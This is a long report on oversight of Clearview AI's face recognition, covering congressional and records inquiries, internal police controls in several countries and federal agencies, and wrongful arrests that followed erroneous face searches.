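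Congress obtained part of the client list that Clearview had refused to give Senator Markey by asking federal agencies. In August 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits those agencies for Congress, published a report on their use of face recognition. FedScoop's *Facial recognition contractor Clearview AI withdraws subpoenas served on nonprofit* reports that 19 of the 24 agencies surveyed used the technology in some form and that four departments used Clearview. In February 2022 Markey and three colleagues used the findings in letters urging several departments to stop using Clearview. The letters, published by Senator Markey's office (2022), name users including the FBI, the Secret Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Air Force. The same four lawmakers had introduced a bill to halt federal use of face recognition, which Congress has not passed.

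The pressure may have influenced Clearview's decision to have its software tested. In June 2020 Ekeland told the House committee that entering NIST's tests would mean translating all of Clearview's code into another programming language. The company entered in 2021. Police buyers also look at NIST rankings, so commercial reasons might have been enough, but *AI Insight Forum* (Ton-That, 2023), a statement to a Senate meeting on AI, lists the tests first among the things the company had done to calm fears. Ton-That also told the senators that Clearview had "engaged with the media to build understanding and trust" and had sought out members of Congress. This fairly describes the interviews and demonstrations, but it omits the calls to Hill's sources and that Markey had written first and been refused.

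Markey (2023) quoted the statement back to him less than three weeks later, in a letter of 20 November with 11 main questions and many sub-questions. Markey asked again for the full list of public and private clients. He also asked for the number of free trials in the past three years, whether the company had ever cut off a police agency, and whether it added data from commercial vendors to what it scraped. These questions were new, and the last came close to asking about the arrest-photo contract. Markey wanted answers by 11 December.

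Markey's letter sometimes overstated the evidence, which makes it easier for a company to reply in generalities. He stated as fact that Minneapolis police had used Clearview against Black Lives Matter protesters in 2020, though in June 2020, citing the same BuzzFeed News article, he had written only that police in cities with protests might be using it. He also wrote that Clearview had misled the public about the rice-cooker case in New York, where the company's claim remains unproven but is not clearly false.

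*Biometrics match the innocent, US Congress asks questions*, in Biometric Update, quotes a general response that Ton-That gave by email, saying that the company complied with "all standards of privacy and law" and looked forward to more conversations with policymakers. Markey had raised the wrongful arrest of a Georgia man after a Clearview search, and Ton-That answered that one false arrest in more than a million searches was too many. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody counts the innocent people who come under suspicion through such searches without a reported arrest. By 2023 Markey's party controlled the Senate, but he was still writing alone, and Biometric Update noted that he had little regulation to show for his efforts.

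### The subpoenas of 2021

In August and September 2021, while Clearview was declining to answer Markey's questions, its lawyers subpoenaed Open the Government, Freddy Martinez and Lucy Parsons Labs, a Chicago group that investigates police surveillance. All three had helped expose the company, and none was a party to any lawsuit against it. Techdirt's *Clearview Tosses Subpoena To Non-Party Transparency Advocates* (2021) quotes a statement in which Open the Government said the company wanted every response to the group's records requests and all the group's communications with the media about Clearview. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview has a heavy-handed plan to scare away organizations and journalists*, the demands covered four years and extended to information about the company's leaders and backers.

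Clearview's lawyer Andrew Lichtman said the subpoenas related to its defence "in multi-district litigation", according to IAPP's *Clearview AI subpoenas advocacy groups*. The federal courts had combined these privacy lawsuits, many of them brought under BIPA, before one judge in Chicago. In an American civil case, a lawyer can subpoena outsiders without first asking a judge, if they hold relevant material and the burden on them is reasonable. Anyone who objects has to do so quickly, usually with a lawyer's help. A broad demand therefore costs a company very little to send but can be expensive for a small nonprofit to resist.

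Part of the demand had a plausible legal use. BIPA exempts some government contractors, and Ekeland had told Markey that the exemption covered Clearview. Police files showing that agencies had hired the company could support that argument. But Clearview already had its own contracts and emails with those agencies. Open the Government's requests and the replies were also on MuckRock's website, where, as Techdirt pointed out, Clearview's lawyers could have downloaded them.

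The request for correspondence with journalists is harder to justify. The BIPA claims depended mainly on whether Clearview had collected people's face templates without their consent, and nothing Martinez wrote to a reporter could change that. Perhaps the lawyers hoped to find campaigners, reporters and the plaintiffs' lawyers working together. Even if they had, that would not have excused Clearview from getting consent.

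The possible harm to sources was much clearer. Emails between a researcher and a reporter often name other people who are helping, give leads that never reach print, and discuss who is afraid of losing a job. Shield laws mostly protect journalists, but the people who write to them have copies of the same emails. By demanding those copies from Martinez, Clearview could have obtained messages that a court might have refused to let it take from Hill. Martinez's own part in the story was already known, because MuckRock had publicly described the joint project in January 2020. The people he and the reporters had written about in their emails were more at risk.

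David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said the subpoenas could be seen as an attempt to "silence critics". Lichtman's explanation does not rule that out, because a lawyer can have a legal reason for a demand and also know it will frighten people. Brody's reading is more persuasive because the demand was broad and focused on press contacts of little use in the case. The company's earlier conduct also supports it. Clearview had already phoned police officers who searched for Hill, and it would have learned from the subpoenas who else had been talking to reporters.

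Politico reported the subpoenas on Friday 24 September, and by the following Tuesday the company had dropped them. Ton-That said he had decided on "further reflection about the scope of the subpoenas" and because of his "strong view of freedom of the press". Techdirt's *Clearview Suffers Brief Bout Of Better Judgment, Drops Subpoena* (2021) welcomed the withdrawal but argued that the company's lawyers should have foreseen the problem. The scope had not changed, so publicity probably explains the timing better than reflection does. If scope had been the only concern, the company could have dropped the request for emails with the press and kept the one for public records.

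Because Clearview withdrew, no judge decided whether the demands were proper. Researchers who receive similar demands therefore have no ruling from this case to rely on.

### What the agencies' files revealed

Others used the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, to try to learn what Clearview and its customers would not tell them. EPIC (2020), a privacy group in Washington, sent requests to several federal agencies on 6 March 2020. That October the ACLU of Northern California, the Immigrant Defense Project, Just Futures Law and Mijente asked the Department of Homeland Security and two of its agencies, ICE and Customs and Border Protection, for their records on Clearview. None of the agencies gave a substantive answer, according to ACLU of Northern California (2021), and the groups sued on 13 April 2021 in federal court in California. In July the agencies agreed to release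 records in batches, and the case has since closed.

The groups' summary of the early batches, ACLU of Northern California's *Records Provide More Insight into ICE Use of Clearview AI*, shows that ICE was using Clearview well before its own privacy safeguards were in place. ICE bought three accounts for its child exploitation unit on 21 June 2019. An internal email from the day before mentioned future use of the app for "any other criminal or person-of-interest categories". Six days after the purchase, an internal review concluded that the product was "privacy sensitive" and needed a privacy impact assessment, a formal study of the risks. ICE did not issue one for nearly a year, but it bought more licences that September.

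On 28 February 2020, two days after Clearview admitted the theft of its client list, staff in ICE's child exploitation unit wrote in an email that they had "recently" learned that agents in the field were using the tool. They sent out a request to find every user, licence and free trial. The timing suggests that ICE managers learned about their agents' use of Clearview from the leak, and perhaps from the resulting news coverage, though the email does not say what prompted the request. Other records linked Clearview to investigations of identity theft and immigration benefits fraud. ICE had publicly described its use as mainly for investigating child exploitation and cybercrime.

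The files included a spreadsheet in which Homeland Security officials logged press coverage. An entry for 11 February 2020 records that the department's civil rights office had reviewed a Vox article about the department's work with Clearview, and that the department did not respond to a request for comment. The entry is labelled "First Amendment" and "Fourth Amendment". Officials also circulated an April 2021 open letter in which Mijente and other groups called for an end to the use of Clearview.

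The groups present this as the department keeping "a close eye" on its critics, but it was much milder than what Clearview did to Hill. The spreadsheet was a log of complaints, and an office that handles civil rights complaints has good reason to read an article alleging violations. Nothing in the summary suggests that officials searched for the reporter's face or tried to find the reporter's sources. The entry is more useful as evidence that officials knew of the constitutional objections within weeks of Hill's article, while field agents were using the app without a finished privacy assessment.

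### Records that a company keeps

Public-records laws apply to government bodies but not to Clearview, so researchers can use them to get only what its customers hold, such as contracts, invoices, sales slides and emails. Martinez obtained Clement's memo this way, and the Legal Aid Society obtained the New York police's emails the same way after it sued. Requests work much less well for free trials, which often left the agency with nothing to release.

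Search logs are especially hard to get. They sit on Clearview's servers, and it is debatable whether a given log belongs to the agency. Federal law covers some records that a contractor keeps for an agency, but state laws vary, and police can often withhold records about open investigations. The logs may also have been deleted. Ekeland told the House committee that customers' search histories "can be regularly purged", and he had told Markey that customers could switch them off. At ICE, the logs of a browser tool that hides agents' identity online lasted only 90 days, and the ACLU's summary could not establish whether agents ran Clearview searches through it.

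Records requests would not have exposed the face alert either. The company set the alert itself, apparently without telling any police force, so no agency is likely to have had a document about it.

Someone suing the vendor can obtain such material, since a court can order a private company to hand over its files. Parties to other lawsuits can subpoena the vendor for it, and Clearview itself used a subpoena against Martinez. In 2024 Google planned to subpoena Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Google to subpoena Clearview over Texas biometrics contracts*. Texas was suing Google under the state's biometric privacy law, and Google wanted records of Clearview's dealings with four Texas law enforcement agencies to argue that the state was punishing one company for what it paid another to do. But documents obtained this way often stay under a court's confidentiality order, so the public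 may never read them.

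## Who checks officers' searches inside police agencies

An officer's own agency can review a search the same week or prevent it, while lawsuits and records requests usually reveal searches months or years later.

Suppose a detective has a picture of a man using a stolen bank card and wants to search for his face. In a well-run agency, senior officers have already approved the app after taking legal and privacy advice, and the detective has learned which photos suit a search and how to compare faces. Before searching, the detective enters a case number and the type of crime, and the system logs the search. A supervisor regularly compares some of the log entries with the case files, and an outside auditor occasionally checks that the supervisor is doing so. These controls depend on one another, because a supervisor can't review unlogged searches and an agency won't train people to use an app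 it doesn't know they have.

### Approving the tool

New Zealand's police tried Clearview in February and March 2020, and the country's privacy commissioner, John Edwards, heard about it from a reporter in May. RNZ, the public broadcaster, had obtained the police's emails under the Official Information Act. According to RNZ's *Police trialled facial recognition tech without clearance* (2020), the head of the police, Andrew Coster, told Edwards that he hadn't known about the trial either. Police spokespeople twice told RNZ that it was still running, then said they had been wrong.

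Coster's ignorance of the trial is less damning because he took up his post after the last search. That search was on 19 March, and he started on 3 April, according to 1News' *Police commit to new rules after unauthorised trial of facial recognition technology* (2020). But the Police Executive, the force's senior leadership, had not approved the trial under his predecessor. New Zealand Police's *Assurance review of emergent technologies* (2020), an internal review that Coster ordered, found that the team running the trial did consult legal and privacy staff and brief an internal governance group, which supported it. The advisers thought a privacy impact assessment and a formal legal review were necessary only if the police went on to use the app as an investigative tool.

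That advice would have been reasonable for a trial on volunteers, but three users ran 49 searches with real case data, in addition to 133 searches for volunteers' faces and other available images. A suspect's photo reaches Clearview's servers whether or not the police call the search a test.

The police gave inconsistent accounts of the results. In RNZ's *Police searched for suspects in unapproved trial of facial recognition tech* (2020), Tom Fitzgerald, the national manager of criminal investigations, estimated about 150 searches for volunteers and 30 for suspects. He mentioned one successful match, for someone whose photo was already in the media, but the review two months later recorded no positive results. Fitzgerald's total and the review's are almost the same, so the police may have sorted the same searches differently, but a good log would have shown whether they did. Fitzgerald also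 said the team had chosen some suspects who looked Māori or Polynesian, partly to find out whether the software struggled with people who weren't European, and that the test "confirmed it didn't work". The team searched for only about five suspects, far too few to show that. Andrew Chen, a researcher at the University of Auckland, suggested a simpler explanation: Clearview drew largely on American sources and might have had few New Zealanders in its gallery.

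The police's Assurance Group carried out the review, and its privacy team had advised on the trial, so the review wasn't independent. It described the force's use of new technology as "reasonably conservative and carefully thought-through", but listed a program for copying material from the dark web that staff had used without formal approval. The Independent Police Conduct Authority (IPCA), the police watchdog, oversaw the review and agreed with its outcome. According to the IPCA's *Use of emergent technologies* (2020), by November 2020 the police had set up a central group, reporting to a member of the Executive, to oversee new technology, and had issued a policy on how staff should propose trials.

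### Training the people who search

The fullest evidence on training is in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which covers how seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments used four face search services, including Clearview, from October 2019 to March 2022. The agencies reported about 63,000 searches and ran about 60,000 of them before requiring any training in face recognition. The true total is higher, because the FBI couldn't count all its searches and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) couldn't count any.

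Trained staff may have run some of the 60,000 searches, since some employees took optional courses. At the FBI, though, only 10 of the 196 people who had used Clearview had completed the bureau's 24-hour course, which teaches staff how to analyse ears, eyes and mouths and how ageing can affect a comparison. Program officials told the FBI's AI Ethics Council that the training was compulsory for the unit whose use of Clearview it was reviewing, when the FBI had only recommended it. The council judged that use ethical partly because of this claim.

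Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of ICE, made training compulsory from March 2021. Over the next thirteen months, 106 of its staff used Clearview, and 15 of them searched before finishing the training. Those 15 ran 569 of the 2,689 searches, or about 38 each, compared with about 23 for each trained user. Eleven of the 15 later completed the training. The official in charge of accounts was supposed to see proof of training before giving anyone access. HSI managers told GAO that they knew of no exceptions, but they had never checked.

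It is hard to know how much a course improves searches. GAO did not judge the content of any course, because there are no national standards to judge it by. The Marshals Service, which hunts fugitives, made training compulsory in February 2023, but the course is Clearview's own, and a vendor has little reason to dwell on its product's mistakes. The service probably did more good by cutting the number of active accounts from 103 to three, because three people are much easier to train and supervise. Everyone else now sends photos to those three.

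### A reason for each search

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, bought two Clearview licences in October 2019 for its child exploitation centre, and staff opened 17 free trial accounts. On 29 January 2020 it told the federal privacy commissioner that it had not used the app. Its privacy staff had consulted internal experts who did not know about the 19 accounts, which were spread across five divisions. The RCMP corrected its answer after hackers stole Clearview's client list.

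The commissioner then asked how many searches the force had run and why. In May the RCMP reported 78 "uses", saying that 19 were to identify victims, 14 were to find known suspects who were evading police, and 45 were tests on officers' own faces, other consenting people or inanimate objects. Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that the RCMP had failed to account for about 85 per cent of them, in *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021).

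The RCMP replied that one use could involve several searches, for example when staff trying to identify a child victim search with pictures taken at different ages or from different angles. The commissioner thought this conceivable but said the RCMP still had not accounted for the searches. Clearview's records label the victim identification accounts separately, so the explanation can be tested further.

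| Purpose | Uses the RCMP reported | Searches Clearview recorded | Searches per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim identification | 19 | 33 | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 59 | 488 | 8.3 |

The explanation about children fits the first row, where the gap is small. Nearly all the missing searches are in the second row, where most of the uses were tests. Officers may well have run eight searches per test, since Clearview was urging new users to reach a hundred, but the RCMP had no records to show that they did and had based its figures on what users remembered.

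The commissioner, Daniel Therrien, went further and wrote that the lack of records showing professional purposes "points to the opposite". That is too strong, because officers who tried the app on one another without writing it down would also have left no records. But neither Therrien nor the RCMP could rule out that an officer had looked up a neighbour.

Until March 2020 the force did not require officers to record a reason for their searches, and it did not suggest that anyone with a trial account had broken a policy. On 5 March it limited face searches to identifying victims of child sexual exploitation in urgent cases and to imminent threats of death or serious injury, and required a senior officer's approval. It later put the accounts under central management and began auditing their use. In January it had promised to assess the privacy risks before using such technology, but by June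 it had finished only the checklist for deciding whether an assessment was needed. Clearview left Canada in July.

Therrien found that the RCMP had broken the federal Privacy Act by collecting information that Clearview had gathered unlawfully. The RCMP disagreed. It had relied on Clearview's assurance that the photos were public, and it argued that it had neither the duty nor the expertise to confirm that a vendor complied with privacy law. But it accepted the recommendations, which gave it a year to train the people who decide on new ways of collecting information, keep track of those decisions, and assess each one before collection starts.

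### The log and the supervisor

In October 2019 a Seattle detective heard about Clearview from a fellow student on a computer forensics course and opened a trial account with his work email address. One of Clearview's founders sent him Clement's memo, which reassured him that the app was legal. He estimated that he ran about 30 searches, 10 for Seattle cases and 20 for other agencies. He found one match, for an outside agency, and warned the investigators there that the technology was "a gray area" and that a prosecutor should decide whether to use the result. He kept no record of the searches or case numbers and did not tell a supervisor.

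Seattle's police had announced that they stopped using face recognition in 2018, and since that November a city ordinance had governed how departments acquire surveillance technology. The city seemed better protected than most, but the ordinance covers tools that "observe or analyze the movements, behavior, or actions of identifiable individuals". Myerberg (2021), who directed the city's Office of Police Accountability, concluded in its *Closed Case Summary* that a searchable database of public photos did not fit this definition. A critic could answer that photos of a man at three demonstrations reveal a good deal about his actions. Myerberg conceded that undocumented use like the detective's was "exactly what the spirit of the law sought to prevent".

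The ordinance had another gap. Mary Dory, an auditor working on the case, told PubliCola that the city could take a tool away from the department, but the ordinance "isn't focused on individual officers who have gone rogue" (*SPD Detective's Use of Prohibited Facial Recognition Software Raises Questions*, 2020). Myerberg therefore had to rely on the general rule that officers should be professional. The detective lost one day's pay.

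The light penalty is easier to understand given that the department had never trained officers on the ordinance and had no policy about it. After an earlier complaint about the detective's use of a drone, his supervisor told him to clear unusual methods with her first, but by his account this happened shortly after he learned of the Clearview complaint. In November 2020 the department emailed all staff a reminder about the ordinance that did not mention face recognition. The following June the Seattle Office of Police Accountability's *Management Action Recommendation* (2021) repeated an earlier request for a policy and training, and recommended that the police chief ban the technology, ask the city to clarify the ordinance, or do both.

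Without a log, Myerberg couldn't check the figure of 30 searches. Therrien had at least been able to compare the RCMP's account with Clearview's records. An agency that relies on the vendor's records has to trust the company's count, and will think to ask for them only if it already knows its officers have accounts.

### Checks from outside

None of the forces discovered the problem through its own controls.

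| Force | How its use of Clearview came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| RCMP | Hackers stole the client list | Finding against the force, which promised new controls |
| New Zealand Police | A reporter's information request | Internal review, then central approval of trials |
| Swedish Police Authority | News reports | A fine and orders from the regulator |
| Seattle Police Department | A complaint to the city's watchdog | One officer's suspension, and a request for a policy |

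Sweden's data protection regulator had stronger powers and used them to penalise the police over Clearview. A few employees had used the app without authorisation between the autumn of 2019 and 3 March 2020, and the police had not made the data protection checks that the law required, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish police fined for unlawful use of facial-recognition app*. The regulator, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY), held the force responsible for failing to take sufficient organisational measures, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Swedish DPA* (2021). IMY fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, according to its *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*. It also ordered them to train their staff, to tell the people whose data had gone to Clearview where secrecy rules allowed, and to have the data erased as far as possible.

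In Seattle, one detective bore the consequences. A fine on the whole force gives its leaders a better reason to find out what their staff are using. The erasure order was weaker because the Swedish police had no access to Clearview's servers and could only ask the company to delete the data.

Regulators usually act after a leak or a complaint, but some outside checks run on a schedule. Seattle's ordinance requires the city's inspector general to review the police's surveillance technologies every year. The office looks at how often the police use each one, who they share the data with and how secure it is. This works for tools that the department has declared, but a reviewer who starts from that list would not find a detective's free trial.

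GAO surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers, and its *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) reports that 14 used face recognition in criminal investigations. All 14 used systems owned by someone outside the federal government, such as a state police force or a company, and only one knew which of these systems its staff were using. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* identifies that agency as ICE. ICE managers were still trying to find their own Clearview users in February 2020, so alarm over the stolen client list may be why the agency knew.

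The 13 agencies that couldn't say included the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Secret Service, CBP, the Marshals Service, the Capitol Police and the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's later audit gives one reason. Headquarters staff at the DEA, the Secret Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told the auditors they hadn't known about the use because employees were on free trials. Those three agencies had run about 7,700 searches in total.

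### What the federal agencies have done since

In 2021 GAO made 26 recommendations, asking each of the 13 agencies to track the outside systems its staff used and then assess the risks of using them. It made another 10 in 2023, mostly on training and privacy. GAO publishes the status of these recommendations, with the latest updates dated from June 2025 to March 2026.

| Audit | Carried out | Closed because the agency said it no longer used outside systems | Open |
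|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 4 | 5 |
| 2023 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The agencies' record is better than the audits suggested. Postal inspectors must now enter the system's name, the date, their own name and a case number for every use. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) reports that HSI reviews its Clearview accounts every year, and the report's web page lists the agencies' progress.

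Most of the unresolved issues are at the Justice Department. In an interim policy in December 2023, it told its agencies to track their staff's use of face recognition. But the department put the final policy on hold, and as of March 2026 neither ATF nor the DEA had set up a tracking system or assessed the risks. The delay is less serious because both had told GAO by April 2023 that they had stopped using commercial services. However, ATF officials said they routinely work with state and local police who may run such searches during a joint investigation, and ATF can't count these without a tracking system.

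GAO closed four recommendations on the agencies' word that they had stopped using the technology. In May 2024 IRS officials told GAO that their criminal investigators had not used an outside system since December 2022 and did not plan to, so GAO dropped its request for a risk assessment. In March 2026 the same division subscribed to Clearview. The division requires a director to approve and record each use, but GAO's published follow-up does not show that it ever assessed the risks. CBP's Office of Field Operations let two other face search services lapse in 2023 and told its staff to stop using such services. CBP signed its contract with Clearview in February 2026. By then the office had developed a course for staff who planned to use any face search service, so CBP had training to offer the new users.

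The Bureau of Indian Affairs, part of the Interior Department, is the clearest recent case. In May 2024 officials told GAO that Interior was planning guidance on face recognition, had recommended a moratorium in the meantime, and had received assurances that none of its law enforcement branches were using it. But the bureau was using Clearview before it announced the purchase that Kimery reported in September 2026. Interior may have lifted the moratorium by then, or the bureau may have treated it as a recommendation, which is how GAO described it.

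The bureau's stated purpose, searching for missing people, is one of the easiest uses to defend. But the procurement notice, which would have let outsiders ask questions, came after the app was in use. The department had also relied on assurances, which were of little use unless someone told it when they stopped being true. GAO was tracking two of Interior's police branches, the Park Police and the Fish and Wildlife Service, but its recommendations did not cover the bureau.

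### Written limits in Miami

In late 2019, Miami's police, like other agencies, had officers using Clearview AI trial accounts without oversight. In *Command Q&A*, an interview on the trade site Officer.com, the department says it discovered about 60 officers and detectives with these accounts and "we really didn't know what they were doing". It limited access to about a dozen detectives and analysts in its Real Time Crime Center and gave them two hours of training. Anyone else who wants a search must email the center with the photo, the case number and the type of crime.

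The department wrote its policy with help from its critics. Aguilar (2024), the assistant chief in charge, told a Senate committee that he had tried to answer Hill's questions, such as what would stop police from identifying the organisers of a peaceful protest or stalking an attractive stranger from a café. He also met local privacy advocates, who hated the idea, and found many of their criticisms reasonable. NBC Miami's *Miami Police Used Facial Recognition Technology in Protester's Arrest* describes the policy, which requires a log of every search and monthly audits, bars searches based on constitutionally protected activity, and does not allow an arrest on a match alone. Police used the technology in the arrest of a protester they accused of throwing rocks at officers, which the policy allows because an alleged crime ends the protection. The exception is sensible, but it leaves the police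 to decide when it applies.

The policy doesn't restrict searches to serious crimes either. Aguilar told the BBC that his force had used Clearview about 450 times in a year for all types of crime, and Biometric Update's *Miami police use Clearview's facial recognition in shoplifting investigations* reports that the crimes ranged from murder to shoplifting.

In written answers after the Senate hearing, Aguilar (2024) stated that the department's use of face recognition "is not withheld from defendants". Nine months later, The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) used records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states to show that police routinely failed to tell the people they arrested. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that Miami officers ran 2,500 searches over four years, which led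 to at least 186 arrests, and told only 7 per cent of the people arrested. Aguilar's answer could still be true if the department told any defendant who asked, but few defendants would think to ask about a search they had never heard of. Confronted with the findings, he acknowledged that officers may not always have informed prosecutors, and promised to train them to record every use in their incident reports, as quoted in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*.

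Miami's rules seem to have changed who could search and what records the department kept. There are no figures for the searches that the original 60 officers ran, so the number the policy prevented is unknown. But the Post could count Miami's searches and arrests, whereas the RCMP couldn't explain most of its own searches. The policy had least effect where it depended on what many officers wrote in their reports afterwards. The monthly audits apparently didn't catch this, perhaps because a search log doesn't show what a defendant was told.

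New York's police have got round their own policy, which allows face searches only against arrest and parole photos. In 2025 the news site The City reported that they had identified a pro-Palestinian protester accused of throwing a rock by having a fire marshal run a Clearview search. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* recounts that the search led to pictures of the 21-year-old student at his high school formal, in a school play and at his graduation. Because no police officer had used the app, the police could claim to have followed the wording of their policy. Since January 2022 the Secret Service has required its staff to record any search they make through a partner agency's system, including the system's name and owner. A similar rule in New York, extended to searches that others run at officers' request, would have required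 the police to record the fire marshal's search.

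## From a match to an arrest and to court

A wrong match does little harm if somebody notices the error before an arrest. After a search, an officer picks a face from the results and looks for other evidence against that person. Police may show a witness a line-up of photos. To arrest someone or search a home, police often need a warrant, which a detective requests in an affidavit, a sworn statement of what the police know. If prosecutors bring charges, they have to share certain evidence with the defence.

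### What a match can establish

A search can at best identify the person in the probe photo. It can't show that this person committed the crime, and police don't always upload a picture of the crime. In Fargo, North Dakota, a woman went to jail after police used Clearview to search for the face on a fake ID. In Cleveland, Ohio, police used Clearview to search for a shopper filmed six days after a murder.

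Officers also have to judge which of the software's candidates, if any, is the right person. In the Cleveland case it returned at least eight photos of several people, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the group filed with other organisations in support of the defendant. A Detroit police employee testified in another case that searches there could return as many as 500 candidates. The brief cites research by the psychologist David White and colleagues, who found that people make errors about half the time when they decide which faces in such a list match the probe photo.

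Useful corroboration therefore has to come from evidence other than the person's appearance, such as fingerprints, phone records or proof of where the person was that day. An officer who compares a driver's licence photo with the surveillance video is only repeating what the software did.

### How a lookalike misleads a witness

In a photo line-up, police put the suspect's picture among "fillers", pictures of people they know were not involved. With five fillers, a witness who is guessing has a one in six chance of picking the suspect, so a pick counts as evidence. This reasoning holds only if an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. When software has chosen the suspect from billions of photos for looking like the culprit, an innocent suspect will usually look more like the culprit than any of the fillers.

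Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect in 60 per cent of line-ups, and pick an innocent one whose name came from an ordinary tip in 10 per cent. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, so a detective who thought guilt and innocence equally likely before the line-up should be about 86 per cent sure after it. If a face search supplied the suspect, witnesses might pick an innocent one 50 per cent of the time. A pick is then only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and the detective should be about 55 per cent sure, even though the witness may feel just as certain.

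Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the ACLU, wrote in April 2026 that tainted line-ups had led to at least seven wrongful arrests. In one of these cases, Detroit police ran video from a petrol station through face-recognition software after a carjacking and put an old photo of Porcha Woodruff in a line-up. The victim picked her, and police arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. In a brief supporting her lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face search is "inherently suggestive".

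Detroit's police have since agreed, in a settlement with Robert Williams, another wrongly arrested man, not to seek an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a line-up. Indiana has a similar state law. Both rules in effect treat the search and the line-up as one piece of evidence, which is sensible because the two depend on the same resemblance.

### Randal Reid

Hill told Reid's story on Fresh Air, whose transcript spells his name Randall Reed. A group of thieves was stealing designer handbags from consignment shops around New Orleans. A detective ran a face from the surveillance footage through Clearview and got a match to Reid, a Black man who lived near Atlanta. Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, issued a warrant for his arrest.

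In November 2022, on the day after Thanksgiving, Reid was driving to his mother's house when several police cars pulled him over. The officers told him he was wanted for theft in Louisiana, where he had never been. He spent about a week in jail and thousands of dollars on lawyers. One of them went to a shop the thieves had visited, saw a still from its camera and realised how much the man in it looked like Reid. The family then sent photos and a video of Reid's face to the police, showing a mole that the thief didn't have, and the authorities dropped the case.

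A careful look at the pictures might have caught the error, but people are poor at this kind of comparison. It would have been better to check whether Reid had been in Louisiana at all, which police appear not to have done, according to Yu and Wessler. Phone or bank records would probably have answered the question, and the detective had time to get them because no one's safety depended on making an arrest for the handbag theft that week.

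### Angela Lipps

The Fargo case began when a woman used a fake ID to defraud banks in the area. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar crime, ran the photo on the ID through Clearview, according to A&E (2026). The software returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo's police passed her name to Fargo's police.

MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) quotes the chief, Dave Zibolski, as saying that his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures of the woman in the banks. West Fargo had searched only with the ID, and Zibolski pointed out that a person who uses a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), a Fargo detective then compared the surveillance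 video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's licence photo, and she became a suspect.

US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after young children. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) traces the rest of the case through her lawsuit. A Tennessee jail held her for several months while the state's courts dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter, so the Fargo warrant was not the only reason for the delay. In October officers took her to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. She and her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the charges and she was released on Christmas Eve after 163 days, having lost her home and her car.

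The easiest check was to ask West Fargo which photo it had used in its search. Zibolski said he learned this in March 2026, eight months after the arrest, and only then sent the surveillance pictures for a search of the state database. Bank records would also have cleared her, and detectives investigating a bank fraud could have obtained them. She claims in her lawsuit that her build, facial features and tattoos were visibly different from those of the woman in the video. West Fargo's police, who ran the search, told MPR News they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

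The software may not have made a mistake. If the fraudster had put a real photo of Lipps on the ID, Clearview correctly identified the face it was given, and a more accurate algorithm would have returned the same name. If the photo showed somebody else, the result was a false match. In either case, the match did not show who had been in the banks.

The department at first said it had used the right safeguards. On 24 March Zibolski acknowledged errors and temporarily barred his officers from using other departments' face recognition. He apologised for the effect on public trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reported in September that Lipps was bringing five claims and that nobody had formally cleared her name. She is asking for $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has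 asked the judge to dismiss the suit for good, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Counting the wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler count 14 people, most of them Black, whom American police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after an erroneous face search, from February 2019 to August 2025. The Federation of American Scientists gave a figure of "at least nine" a month earlier. The ACLU's count is probably higher because it included cases that had only recently come to light. The fourteenth person, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in jail in 2021, but the ACLU publicised her case only in 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Kentucky man who is not on the list, would be the fifteenth if the allegations in his lawsuit are true.

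News coverage can overstate Clearview's part in these arrests. The ACLU's brief in the Cleveland case attributes at least two of them to wrong Clearview results, citing reports about Reid and Lipps. Reason's article on Lipps also mentions a homeless man whom Miami police identified with Clearview in 2023 and arrested without sufficient grounds. That arrest may also have been wrongful, but the complaint is about the lack of grounds, not a mistaken identification. Electric 94.9 attributes Lipps's arrest to a "face recognition camera", although no camera identified her.

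The table gives seven of the 14 cases, with the evidence that pointed away from the person arrested.

| Person arrested | Clearview search? | What pointed to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Randal Reid | Yes | Lived in another state; had a mole the thief lacked |
| Angela Lipps | Yes | Bank records from Tennessee; tattoos and build |
| Kimberlee Williams | Unknown | Social media posts tagged with places in Oklahoma |
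| Robert Dillon | Not reported | Home 300 miles away; licence-plate data |
| Porcha Woodruff | Not reported | Eight months pregnant |
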